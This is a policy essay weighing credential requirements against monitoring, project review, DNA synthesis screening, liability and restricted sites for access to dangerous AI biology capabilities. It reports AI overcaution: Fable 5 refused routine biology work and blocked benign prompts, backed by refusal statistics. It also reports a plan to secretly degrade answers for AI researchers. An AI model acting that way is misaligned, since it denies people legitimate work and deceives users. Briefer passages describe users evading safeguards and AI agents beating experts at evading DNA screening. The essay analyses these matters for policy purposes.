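- Catastrophe Avoidance covers a narrow range of the most dangerous material, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens or get round DNA screening. Developers should remove it from training data, and models should refuse it to everyone except vetted researchers who check whether the removal worked.
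- Biomedical DURC, short for dual-use research of concern, includes detailed methods for engineering viruses, measuring them, and growing them through repeated rounds of cells or animals. Verified scientists under institutional oversight should have access.
- Related Biology covers ordinary biology and general questions about risky subjects. It should be open to all.

Credentials therefore affect access only to the middle set. Even a distinguished virologist would be refused material in the first set, because Marshall and colleagues consider it too dangerous to release on the basis of a credential. Within the middle set, developers could still use a separate label to withhold answers about particular pathogens that the US government regulates. Anthropic's High-risk Use grant, which reportedly removes the life-science safeguards for an approved project, seems to allow broader access than this.

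Marshall and colleagues concede that their middle tier faces serious obstacles. Users can share their credentials, impostors can fake them, and institutions vary in how well they supervise and monitor research. Verifying someone's identity also does not reveal their intent. Better security, such as Anthropic's login rules for some cybersecurity users, can reduce sharing and impersonation but does not solve that last problem.

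### Giving defenders an advantage

Under differential access, a strategy proposed for cybersecurity in 2025, AI developers would use access rules to give the people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers, as well as to keep attackers out.

A developer would first rate the model's hacking skill on a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. It would then rate possible users on their ability to use the model well and securely, and on how much other people depend on them. It would promote weak models widely, perhaps with subsidies, release stronger ones selectively, and give the strongest only to a few chosen defenders. The makers of operating systems would be among the first to get access, because fixing a flaw in their software protects all their customers from it.

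The proposal adds a security risk to the second premise. Attackers may steal a powerful model, build their own or use an open one that is only slightly weaker. If defenders have nothing comparable, a rule meant to prevent attacks has left them more exposed. Many schools, hospitals and water utilities could not use such a model even if they had access, so the developer would give priority to the suppliers that protect them. Alternatively, the model's operator could run test attacks on these organisations' systems and share only the results.

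Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it released Mythos early to selected organisations. SecureBio says this gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses, but notes that it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. SecureBio wants a national standard instead, one that would withhold advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

Chan and colleagues also list early access for qualified defenders among the proposals for biology. Vaccine developers and public-health laboratories would be obvious candidates, but a head start of a few weeks would help them less than it helps software makers, because vaccines need trials and manufacturing. Ranking users by how many people depend on them would also favour large organisations, so a virologist at a small institute could pass every test of trustworthiness and still be a low priority.

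### Strong and weak versions

The case for credentials has a strong version, in which access requires a state licence or accredited qualification, and a weak version, in which credentials are one signal among several and other evidence can take their place.

Steinbruner and colleagues proposed a strong version of credential-based access for laboratory research, a mandatory worldwide system in which only "licensed researchers working at licensed facilities" could do work of concern. Local bodies would review the least dangerous projects, national bodies would review work with agents such as anthrax, and an international body would have to approve work with smallpox or anything worse. They wanted to guard against honest scientists' mistakes as well as malice, which makes a test of competence more relevant. But they did not rely on the licence alone, since independent reviewers would still examine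 each project.

Among proposals for AI, Wybitul's comes closest to the strong version because it uses certificates for high-risk answers, but it also recommends manual approval for people who cannot get a certificate. Carter and Butchello support the weak version. So do Marshall and colleagues, who ask for verified scientists under institutional oversight but not for a licence. The AI companies' current programmes also follow the weak version. SecureBio's national standard could take either form.

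Feldman and colleagues propose a middle option. Users would not need a licence, but an institution would have to vouch for each of them. Institutions could sponsor outsiders, but a scientist without a sponsor would be shut out, just as one without a licence would be under the strong version. For the riskiest models, Feldman and colleagues also suggest that the federal government could vet individual researchers.

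The four premises support only the weak version, because they imply that facts about a requester are useful but not that any one fact is indispensable. The strong version also needs the premise that no other evidence can replace the licence. The best argument for the strong version is probably that it would make access rules consistent. Companies competing for customers may be tempted to lower their standards, whereas a state could set one standard for all of them, and a person who lost a licence would lose access everywhere. The shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues propose would achieve some of this consistency without a licence.

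The strong version also needs more evidence than the weak one. The weak version can hold even if credentials predict behaviour poorly, provided they add something to the other checks. The strong version would exclude every unlicensed scientist, however good their other evidence, so its supporters have to show that the licence itself prevents enough harm to justify excluding them. Research biology has no such licence, so supporters would also have to create one first.

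## The case against credential requirements

People object to credential requirements for reasons that are not always compatible. Economists who distrust licences worry about the power of the state and the professions. Some scientists worry about losing discoveries if only people at recognised institutions can use the best tools. Other critics accept that somebody should restrict access to dangerous capabilities, but do not think a private company should choose who gets it.

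### Friedman's argument against licences

Friedman argues that the pressure for licensing laws "invariably comes from members of the occupation itself", although legislatures say the laws protect the public. Barbers care a great deal about the rules of barbering, but their customers spend too little on haircuts to go to the legislature and testify. Practitioners also end up running the system, because only plumbers can judge who is a good plumber. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found in the 1950s that 75% of American licensing boards consisted entirely of people licensed in the occupation.

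He argues that boards with this much discretion start to demand things unrelated to skill. A 1952 Texas law required pharmacists to swear that they were not Communists. The American Medical Association recommended that states license only citizens as doctors. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after 1933, but the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the next five years than in the previous five.

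On 12 June 2026 the White House imposed a nationality rule on AI access, banning foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The ban would have covered a French virologist working in Boston but not an American with no training. A government that fears foreign weapons programmes has a better reason for such a rule than the medical association had, but nationality is still a crude guide to what an individual scientist will do.

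Friedman thought the profession's power came mainly from its control of the medical schools, before anyone applied for a licence. States licensed only graduates of approved schools, and nearly all states used the association's list. When its council told schools in the 1930s that they were admitting too many students, every school cut its numbers within a year or two. Friedman thought most doctors sincerely wanted high standards but overlooked the patients who would get no doctor at all, and he did not accuse them of plotting to raise their incomes. Feldman and colleagues' proposal for AI would depend on a similar list, since a company would accept endorsements only from institutions it trusts. Whoever compiled that list would have more influence over access than anyone who checked an individual scientist's credentials.

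Milton Friedman doubted that licences make doctors better. He argued that an examination passed decades ago shows little about a doctor's skill today, and that the shortage of doctors caused by licensing sends some patients to people with no training. He also thought that barriers encourage people to find ways round them, and that this partly explained the growth of osteopathy and chiropractic.

Friedman preferred certification to licensing because it leaves the choice to the customer and limits how far insiders can exploit their position. If certified accountants keep their numbers too low and their fees too high, clients can hire uncertified ones, which licensing would forbid. He had doubts even about certification by government, because universities, testing laboratories and department stores already vouch for people and products. He also expected each level of control to lead to the next.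 Gellhorn's account of barbers is an example. None of 18 states studied in 1929 required barbers to graduate from a barber college, but by the 1950s states typically required at least a thousand hours of instruction at one.

Most other sceptics have been less sweeping. Gellhorn wanted to improve licensing procedures rather than abolish licensing. Kleiner focused on measuring licensing's effects. In a 2015 proposal for the Hamilton Project at Brookings, he asked states to weigh costs against benefits before licensing another occupation and, where politically feasible, to replace some existing licences with certification or drop them entirely. Kleiner's approach suits AI better than Friedman's general presumption against licensing because it involves weighing the benefits of each access requirement against its drawbacks.

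### When strangers bear the harm

Friedman conceded that if a doctor could set off an epidemic, everybody might conceivably agree to restrict medicine to competent people, including the patient and the doctor whom the rule would bind. He never properly answers this argument. His conclusion that certification satisfies nearly every case for licensing addresses the concern that patients choose badly, but not the harm to strangers who catch the disease.

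His other safeguard is the courts. In the free market for medicine he imagines, practitioners would still be liable for harm they cause through fraud or negligence. Liability can work when the person at fault can pay and fears a lawsuit, but it would fail in a pandemic, as would the indemnity in OpenAI's biology terms.

Friedman insisted on weighing the costs of licensing against its benefits, and the risk of a pandemic changes that balance enormously. Suppose, with invented figures, that a credential requirement costs science $1 billion a year in delayed work and that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The requirement would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000, whereas no plausible harm from bad barbering could justify a licence for so small a reduction in risk.

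This calculation justifies even a very burdensome credential requirement if it works, but it does not show that any requirement does. If attackers can easily get the same capabilities elsewhere, the reduction in risk may be far smaller than one in 10,000. The calculation must also count the harm from delayed work, because a vaccine that arrives a year late harms strangers too. The size of the potential disaster is therefore not enough on its own to justify credential requirements.

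Friedman's remarks on firearms are closer to the AI problem, because they concern deliberate violence. He suggested tentatively that registering gun shops might be justified, since it could help the police trace who had access to a weapon and keep weapons from likely criminals. He also warned that registers are a step towards making everyone carry an identity card. Still, his reasoning gives some support to checking and recording who uses a dangerous capability, though almost none to requiring a doctorate.

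### Outsiders and open science

Friedman also argued that licensing slows discovery, a point scientists often make without his economics. Advances, he wrote, often come from "crackpots and quacks and people who have no standing in the profession". Perhaps only one faith healer in many thousands would ever improve medicine, but a rule that admits only people with orthodox training reduces the number of experiments. The argument holds even if outsiders are not good on average, as long as a few of them try things that insiders would not.

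Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who first described bacteria in the 1670s, was a cloth merchant without a university education. Today's outsiders include students between posts and members of community laboratories, where amateurs do biology together with shared equipment. Fully qualified scientists can also be outsiders because of where they work. Laboratories in Botswana and South Africa were the first to report the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, in November 2021. Under the rules Anthropic set when it released Mythos 5.1 last September, they would have had to wait behind American organisations for access. Anthropic's terms exclude China, Iran and Russia entirely, according to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, so scientists there cannot use Claude whatever their qualifications.

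These examples support the claim that holding a credential depends more on a person's institution and location than on how careful they are. Anthropic's biology cases also support it, because the people whose requests alarmed the company were working scientists. A check of job titles would admit a reckless professor and exclude a careful amateur who may be safer.

The harm a credential requirement would do to science depends mostly on how much it covers. Few discoveries by amateurs have required detailed methods for making viruses more dangerous, and a community laboratory that grows harmless bacteria does not need them. Restricting molecular design, which Anthropic treats as dual-use, would affect more legitimate work, because the field includes enzymes that break down plastic as well as proteins that help viruses enter cells. A student without credentials who is working on such an enzyme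 would lose real help for very little gain in safety. The total loss is hard to estimate because there is no record of the discoveries people would otherwise have made.

### What scientists said about the 2026 blocks

The best-known complaints about Fable 5 came from people with excellent credentials. Claburn (2026) collected several the day after the launch in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, said that Anthropic's programming tool switched to the older Opus model at the start of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and professor at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the classifier flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable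 5 for laboratory management software that involves no research.

Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, posted a mock reply from the company's model: "Working on AI for cancer? Sorry, I can't help you" (quoted in pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*). He also mocked a separate restriction on building AI systems, so only part of his complaint was about biology.

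Independent tests suggest that such experiences were typical for biologists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI.

Other models make similar mistakes. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 specialists wrote 61 routine research tasks and 46 constructed threats. The models' refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats. When asked directly to do the work, models refused legitimate research more often than they refused the threats.

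An Anthropic spokesperson told Claburn that the safeguards had been too strict and that the company was working to reduce wrong refusals in biological research. The August revision followed. Anthropic defended the original decision, arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

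Not all these complaints count against credential gates. Famulare and Unutmaz objected to a classifier, and both would probably pass any sensible check of their qualifications, so a working gate would have helped them. Their real grievance is that Anthropic blocked the work in June but did not open its verification programme more widely until mid-September. The complaints do show how a crude classifier affects people who cannot get through a gate. A scientist without an institution would have had the same problem as Famulare, with no prospect of an exemption.

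### A licensing board without a statute

Medical boards in the United States are imperfect, but legislatures create them, and doctors can challenge their decisions in court. An AI company writes its own rules, applies them, and hears any complaints. The software firm IntuitionLabs describes the biology restrictions on Fable 5.1 as "appealable", but an appeal heard only by the model's developer would not provide outside review.

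Friedman distrusted this kind of power too. Writing about businesses that claim a duty to serve society, he asked, "Can self-selected private individuals decide what the social interest is?" He thought that if executives took on public functions, the public would eventually insist on choosing them. The founder of Abliteration.ai, who gave Claburn only the name Devon, made a similar complaint, predicting that people would not accept companies that "centralize control over their lives and what they can have information about". Devon has a business interest in this view, since Abliteration.ai removes safeguards from AI models, but many people without that interest share the concern.

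The restriction that Neyshabur mocked gave critics their best evidence. Fable 5 notified users when it switched models over a biology question. When users were detected working on advanced language models, however, Anthropic planned to weaken the answers without telling them, for example by altering their prompts. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Within two days Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it told Wired in a statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). The company deserves credit for acting quickly, but it was responding to a public outcry that five people in a vaccine start-up could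 not have caused.

Companies also balance safety and access very differently. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Some users who asked for help with poisons or biological weapons received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Anthropic erred towards refusing and OpenAI towards answering, but executives at both companies made the choice, and the people it affected had no say.

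Anthropic has a further conflict of interest, because it now does biology research. In September it announced that AI agents at its research laboratory had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses, as Hunt reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). There is no sign that Anthropic has refused access to a scientific rival. But like the plumbers on Friedman's licensing boards, it has power over some of its competitors, because it decides which biologists may use its best model.

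The companies' best reply is that nobody else is deciding who should get access. The physician Céline Gounder, discussing Anthropic's five biology cases in *Anthropic report* (2026), pointed out that the company had blocked the requests voluntarily and that there were "no legal guardrails" against such use. If Anthropic stopped, no public body would take over. Anthropic has also brought in some outside views by developing its verification programme with the US government and asking unnamed external experts to comment on the August rules.

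A company can add that its refusal is much weaker than the state's. An unlicensed surgeon who operates can go to prison, while a biologist whom Anthropic turns away can try another supplier. The platform behind the chikungunya grant application automatically passed requests that Claude rejected to a different model, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But the choice of suppliers that makes a private refusal tolerable also makes it easy to evade. Companies could prevent this by sharing lists of excluded users, as Feldman and colleagues propose, but a scientist on such a list would have nowhere else to go. The companies would then in effect be running a licensing system, and they would need a legislature's authority and an independent appeals process to justify it.

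## The case for controlling conduct, projects or materials instead

Some critics of credential gates still want tight control over the most dangerous AI capabilities. They would base that control on what people do with a model, which project the work belongs to, or whether a design can be made into a physical organism. A careful amateur could then get help that a reckless professor could not. Other critics would make users or their institutions pay for harm they cause, or would withhold a few capabilities from almost everybody, including professors.

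### Monitoring conduct

A company that monitors conduct gives people access and then studies what they ask over weeks or months. Software flags requests that depart from a user's declared purpose and harmless-looking questions that add up to a dangerous project. An employee examines the record, asks the user to explain it, and withdraws access if the explanation is unconvincing. Anthropic reportedly does this inside its biology programme, but a company could also do it for users who have shown no qualifications.

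Classifiers that check one request at a time miss a project split into small steps, and software can now do the splitting. Chan and colleagues report that programs that let a model plan a task and use other tools can produce help that the model alone would refuse to give. A reviewer who sees the whole series of requests is more likely to recognise the project.

The main difficulty is that attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of a company's 100,000 biology users plan an attack, and that its software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The software would flag 9 attackers and about 1,000 honest users, so suspending everyone it flagged would mostly punish honest people. Human review helps, but a reviewer can read the full record and still not know what the work is for, as happened in Anthropic's biology cases.

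Evading safeguards is easier to judge than some other conduct because a company can ban it without determining the user's intent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), people in the cases Anthropic reported had got round its safeguards, including those that block users in certain regions. Rules on conduct probably work best when they forbid something visible, such as hiding a location or sharing an account.

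Monitoring also acts late. Withdrawing a user's access does not take back answers already given, so monitoring protects best against projects that need many answers. It also covers only the company's own service. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) points out that people can download open models, modify them and run them with no company watching. In a survey that Chan and colleagues review, 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Prescription monitoring offers some evidence on how well monitoring deters determined abusers.

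### Approving projects

Before doctors test a new drug on patients, an ethics committee must approve the plan. An AI company could likewise unlock a capability for any project that a competent committee had approved, whoever was on the team.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, creates such a system for federally funded biology. It concerns "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, for instance by helping it spread or defeat a vaccine, and could seriously harm society. The policy bars federal funding for that work. Projects that might turn into it go through four steps:

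1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the project meets, or might meet, the definition.
2. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits. It needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency is considering the project, the committee and the scientist also write a plan for keeping the experiments clear of prohibited work.
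3. A national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. Its members include specialists in biology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security.
4. The funding agency decides. The committee then checks a funded project at least once a year, and the scientist must stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have become prohibited.

The national body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern, which discourages false answers at the first step. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

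But a committee reviews a plan, and someone who intends harm can submit a good one. The chikungunya grant application might well have satisfied a committee at the military institute that was to do the work. A state with a secret weapons programme could appoint its own committee.

The American system would also miss most of what people do with an AI model. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern takes part. Even if the five-person vaccine start-up had federal money, it could ask a model which mutations would defeat its vaccine. The rules on gain-of-function work would apply only if it planned to make those variants in the laboratory. An AI company that wanted to rely on project approval would therefore need committees to review computer work that they can now largely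 ignore.

The start-up would struggle to form a committee anyway, because all five of its people work on the vaccine and one of them also manages the office. A committee serving several small firms could solve that problem. The delay is harder to fix, because a 90-day review is tolerable for a grant that runs for years but long for six months of High-risk Use access at Anthropic.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

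A designed gene is only a string of the letters A, C, G and T until somebody makes the molecule. Laboratories usually order the molecule online from a specialist company, although some now own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site. Chan and colleagues call synthesis the natural place for a safeguard. Screening at that point works whichever model produced the design, including one that somebody downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

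DNA suppliers check both the order and the customer. Software divides the order into short stretches and compares each with databases of known genomes. If a stretch closely matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags it, and staff ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. They then fill the order, refuse it or report it. The 2024 US framework required suppliers to examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Suppliers did not have to verify a customer's legitimacy when the matching sequence posed no known risk.

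Who the customer is therefore matters mainly when the order is worrying. A student does not need a doctorate to order an enzyme that breaks down plastic, but a supplier should question anyone who requests part of the smallpox genome.

AI makes comparing sequences with the lists less reliable, because the comparison misses the unfamiliar designs that Feldman and colleagues warned about. In one set of tests that Chan and colleagues review, every AI agent beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading DNA screening. The US health department's guidance (HHS, 2023) had already recommended looking for sequences designed to get round the lists.

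### The US screening policy of 2026

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. The AI companies had an interest in a safeguard that other firms would operate. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would bear much of the cost, also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

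Congress has not passed such a law. On 5 November the White House issued a National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which makes the requirement a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describe the main duties.

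| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Anyone receiving federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient | Buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers |
| Certified suppliers | Submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a verified screener, verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years |
| Suppliers of benchtop synthesisers | Sell machines that refuse any job a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use |
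| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Write the standards, verify screeners, test screeners and suppliers with simulated attacks, maintain the list of dangerous sequences |
| Health department, with the agriculture department | Publish the list of certified suppliers |

The government is phasing in these duties over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The main improvement on the 2024 framework is that NIST will test the screening, which suppliers used to vouch for largely by themselves.

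The biggest gap is that the start-up, if investors fund it, may go on buying from a company that screens nothing. NTI expects some suppliers to screen everyone because they serve both publicly and privately funded customers, but suppliers with only privately funded customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

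*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language report based on coverage in *Science*, describes other gaps that biologists found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many short pieces of DNA from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back existing machines but do not have to. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

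The policy also binds only people who take American money. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that its standards could still spread, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them. She also lists regulatory capture among the risks. Large suppliers can afford certification more easily than small ones, so incumbents could benefit much as they do from occupational licences.

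Incomplete screening can still be useful. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 suppliers out of 100 screened, and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, 28 would still fill it. An attacker who didn't know which 28 would face a 72% risk of discovery on each attempt. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are lax.

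### Making users or institutions pay

Under liability rules, people may use a capability but must pay for any harm they cause. Victims or the government can sue afterwards, or the law can require users to buy insurance beforehand, so that an insurer inspects them and sets a premium. Biosecurity specialists have given this idea little attention. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of about 200 pages, covers liability for the biological risks of AI models in a three-page appendix.

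As with OpenAI's indemnity, nobody can pay more than they own. Suppose the start-up has $2 million, a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and better laboratory equipment would cut the chance that the firm causes one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The equipment would reduce the expected damage to the world by $900 million, but it would reduce the firm's own expected loss by only $180, because the firm can lose at most $2 million in court. If the equipment cost $100,000, the threat of a lawsuit would not give the firm enough financial reason to buy it.

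Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents, because an insurer with more to lose could demand the equipment. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion, and insurance generally excludes harm the policyholder causes on purpose.

Liability is even less effective against a deliberate attacker. Someone who expects to die in the attack or accepts life in prison has no use for the assets a court could take, and someone who expects to escape detection does not fear a court either. Liability could still influence people around the attacker, such as an employer who could be sued for ignoring warnings.

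The two American policies of 2026 use this influence without waiting for an outbreak. Under both, an institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years because of one researcher's violation. A large university has far more to lose than any of its scientists and can supervise them every day. But under the July policy, a university can lose funding because a scientist failed to recognise that an experiment had become prohibited, and some may drop useful vaccine research to avoid that risk. The penalty would not affect a privately funded firm, which has no federal funding to lose.

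### Keeping some abilities from nearly everyone

All these controls make sense only if somebody outside the AI company should have the capability. A stricter view is that a few capabilities are too dangerous even for vetted specialists at ordinary universities. The July policy applies this view to laboratory research. It describes some work as so risky that it "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", and no credential exempts anyone from the funding ban. Marshall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the most dangerous answers an AI model can give.

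The handling of smallpox is a precedent for a slightly less absolute rule. Only two laboratories in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the live virus. An AI company could similarly run a model without biology safeguards on isolated computers at a few secured sites. Scientists would travel there to use it, and staff would examine anything the scientists wanted to take away.

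The argument for such a short list holds even if vetting is careful. Suppose each approved user has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing the capability in a given year. The chance that at least one user misuses it that year is about 39% with 50,000 approved users and 0.2% with 200.

Limiting access to secured sites would disadvantage everyone who can't work at one. A virologist in Nairobi might never get a place, and the established laboratories that run the sites would gain an advantage over their rivals. The restriction seems acceptable for instructions on obtaining live pathogens or defeating DNA screening, which few honest scientists need, but it would be a poor rule for predicting how a virus escapes antibodies, which vaccine developers routinely need to do.

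### What each control must know about the user

Advocates of credentials reply that all of these controls depend on vetting. If a company bans an anonymous account, the same person can soon return under another name. Courts need to know whom to hold responsible, and secured sites need to know whom to admit. The July policy requires the names and affiliations of a project's key personnel, and the November policy requires suppliers to verify customers.

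They are right about identity, but most of these controls need much less than a professional qualification.

| Control | What it must know about the user | Can it replace a credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct monitoring | That one real person stands behind each account | Yes, where a single answer does little harm |
| Project approval | Who is on the team and who supervises it | It can replace a degree, because the committee judges the team along with the plan, but it usually relies on an affiliation |
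| DNA screening | The customer's identity and, for flagged orders, a legitimate use | Partly: AI companies could relax their rules for designs that are harmless until somebody makes the DNA |
| Liability | Who caused the harm and what they own | No, it only supplements other checks |
| Secured sites | As much as a background check can find | No, they need stricter vetting of fewer people |

Combining several controls adds less protection than it seems to if they all rely on the same fact. If the AI company, the project committee and the DNA supplier all accept a university post as sufficient evidence, an insider at that university would pass all three checks. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can also get round monitoring. Comparing a DNA order with known pathogens is a more independent check, because the result doesn't depend on who placed the order. But it loses much of its value if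 the supplier lets a flagged order through because the customer has an impressive title.

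## Does occupational licensing raise quality or reduce accidental harm?

Licensing can make work safer. After American states began requiring midwives to hold licences in the early twentieth century, fewer women died in childbirth. Researchers have found much less benefit from later rules that made dentists, accountants and others train longer or pass harder tests, but several of those rules raised prices or kept people out of those professions. The contrast matters for AI because a credential requirement for dangerous biology capabilities would apply both to scientists with years of training and to people who have never worked in a laboratory.

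### Comparing laws instead of people

The simplest test would compare the work of licensed and unlicensed practitioners, but the two groups often serve different clients. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes several American studies from the 1910s and 1920s that found higher death rates among mothers who gave birth with a doctor than among those who had a trained midwife. Doctors were partly to blame, because they carried infections from other patients and used forceps too often. But families and midwives called doctors to the most difficult births, so researchers cannot tell from the raw death rates how much harm the doctors did.

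People who choose to study for a certificate may have been more careful to begin with. If so, they would do better work even if the course taught them nothing. Economists try to remove this effect because they want to know what a licensing law achieves. But if careful people tend to hold a certificate, an AI company can use it to pick careful users, whether or not the course made them careful. That advantage could shrink once the certificate gives access to valuable AI capabilities, since careless people would then have a reason to get one.

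A comparison of practitioners also leaves out people who get no service. If licensing makes dentists better but more expensive, some families will go without dental care. A study of dentists' patients would measure the improvement in care but exclude those families' untreated dental problems.

Economists therefore compare places with different laws, preferably before and after a change. In an invented example, one state starts licensing midwives in 1915 and its neighbour does not. Over the next ten years, deaths in childbirth fall from 700 to 600 per 100,000 births in the licensing state and from 700 to 650 in the neighbouring state. The comparison suggests that the licensing state's death rate would have fallen by 50 anyway, perhaps because of cleaner water or better food, so economists would attribute the other 50 to licensing. That estimate covers all births in the state, including those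 to women who could no longer find or afford a midwife.

The method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if deaths in the two states would have followed the same trend without the law. If the licensing state also opened free maternity clinics in 1915, the clinics may explain the fall in deaths. Researchers therefore check whether deaths were already falling faster in the licensing state before the law, and whether the law seems to have reduced deaths that midwives could not have prevented. An apparent effect on malaria deaths, for example, would suggest that something else had changed.

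### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

Anderson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that licensing can save lives. In 1900, about 95% of American births took place at home, with a doctor or midwife in charge. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, nearly half of them from puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract. Since one person was usually solely responsible for the birth, a change in that person's skill could show up directly in the number of deaths, whereas in a modern hospital dozens of specialists affect the result.

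Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring licences for midwives, who had previously worked there without any regulation. The requirements varied widely. California, Washington and Wisconsin required applicants to hold a diploma from a recognised midwifery school and pass a state examination. Mississippi required neither, and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong.

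Anderson and colleagues compared annual death counts in states before and after these laws, adjusting for population, the supply and regulation of doctors, public-health spending, and water and milk quality. Licensing reduced deaths in childbirth by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births in one calculation. Midwives attended only some births, so the benefit to their own clients was probably larger. If they attended 40% of births and the laws did not change that share, deaths among their clients fell by about 18%.

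The result held up well under checks. Deaths had not begun to fall faster in the year before a law took effect. Licensing had no clear effect on tetanus or on blood infections unrelated to childbirth, so a general improvement in hygiene does not seem to explain the result. Deaths from vaguely described causes also did not rise, though they might have if licensed midwives had started disguising deaths in childbirth as something else.

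City records point to a similar effect, but its estimated size depends on the method. In data from 539 cities and towns between 1900 and 1917, licensing appeared to cut maternal deaths by 19–22%. When Anderson and colleagues allowed each city or town its own long-term trend, the estimate fell to 6.7%.

In eight of the 18 states with death counts from both before and after the licensing law, a midwife could qualify by taking basic instruction from a public-health nurse or county health officer. These minimal requirements reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. Requiring an examination had no measurable additional effect. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have reduced deaths further, but only five states did so and the difference could have been due to chance.

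A health official in South Carolina described the instruction there as mainly "what not to do, and the simple rules for ordinary cleanliness". Midwives also had to attend four births under a nurse's supervision before they got a permit. Many states forbade licensed midwives to use forceps or give drugs, and trainers told them to call a doctor at signs of trouble. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from limiting what midwives did rather than who could be one. Anderson and colleagues cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of excluding people or restricting their methods.

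The study found no sign that the laws reduced the number of professional midwives. Its best estimate was an increase of about 12 midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, from an average of 74, but the estimate was uncertain and there may have been no change. The census largely missed the relatives and neighbours who helped at a birth or two each year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

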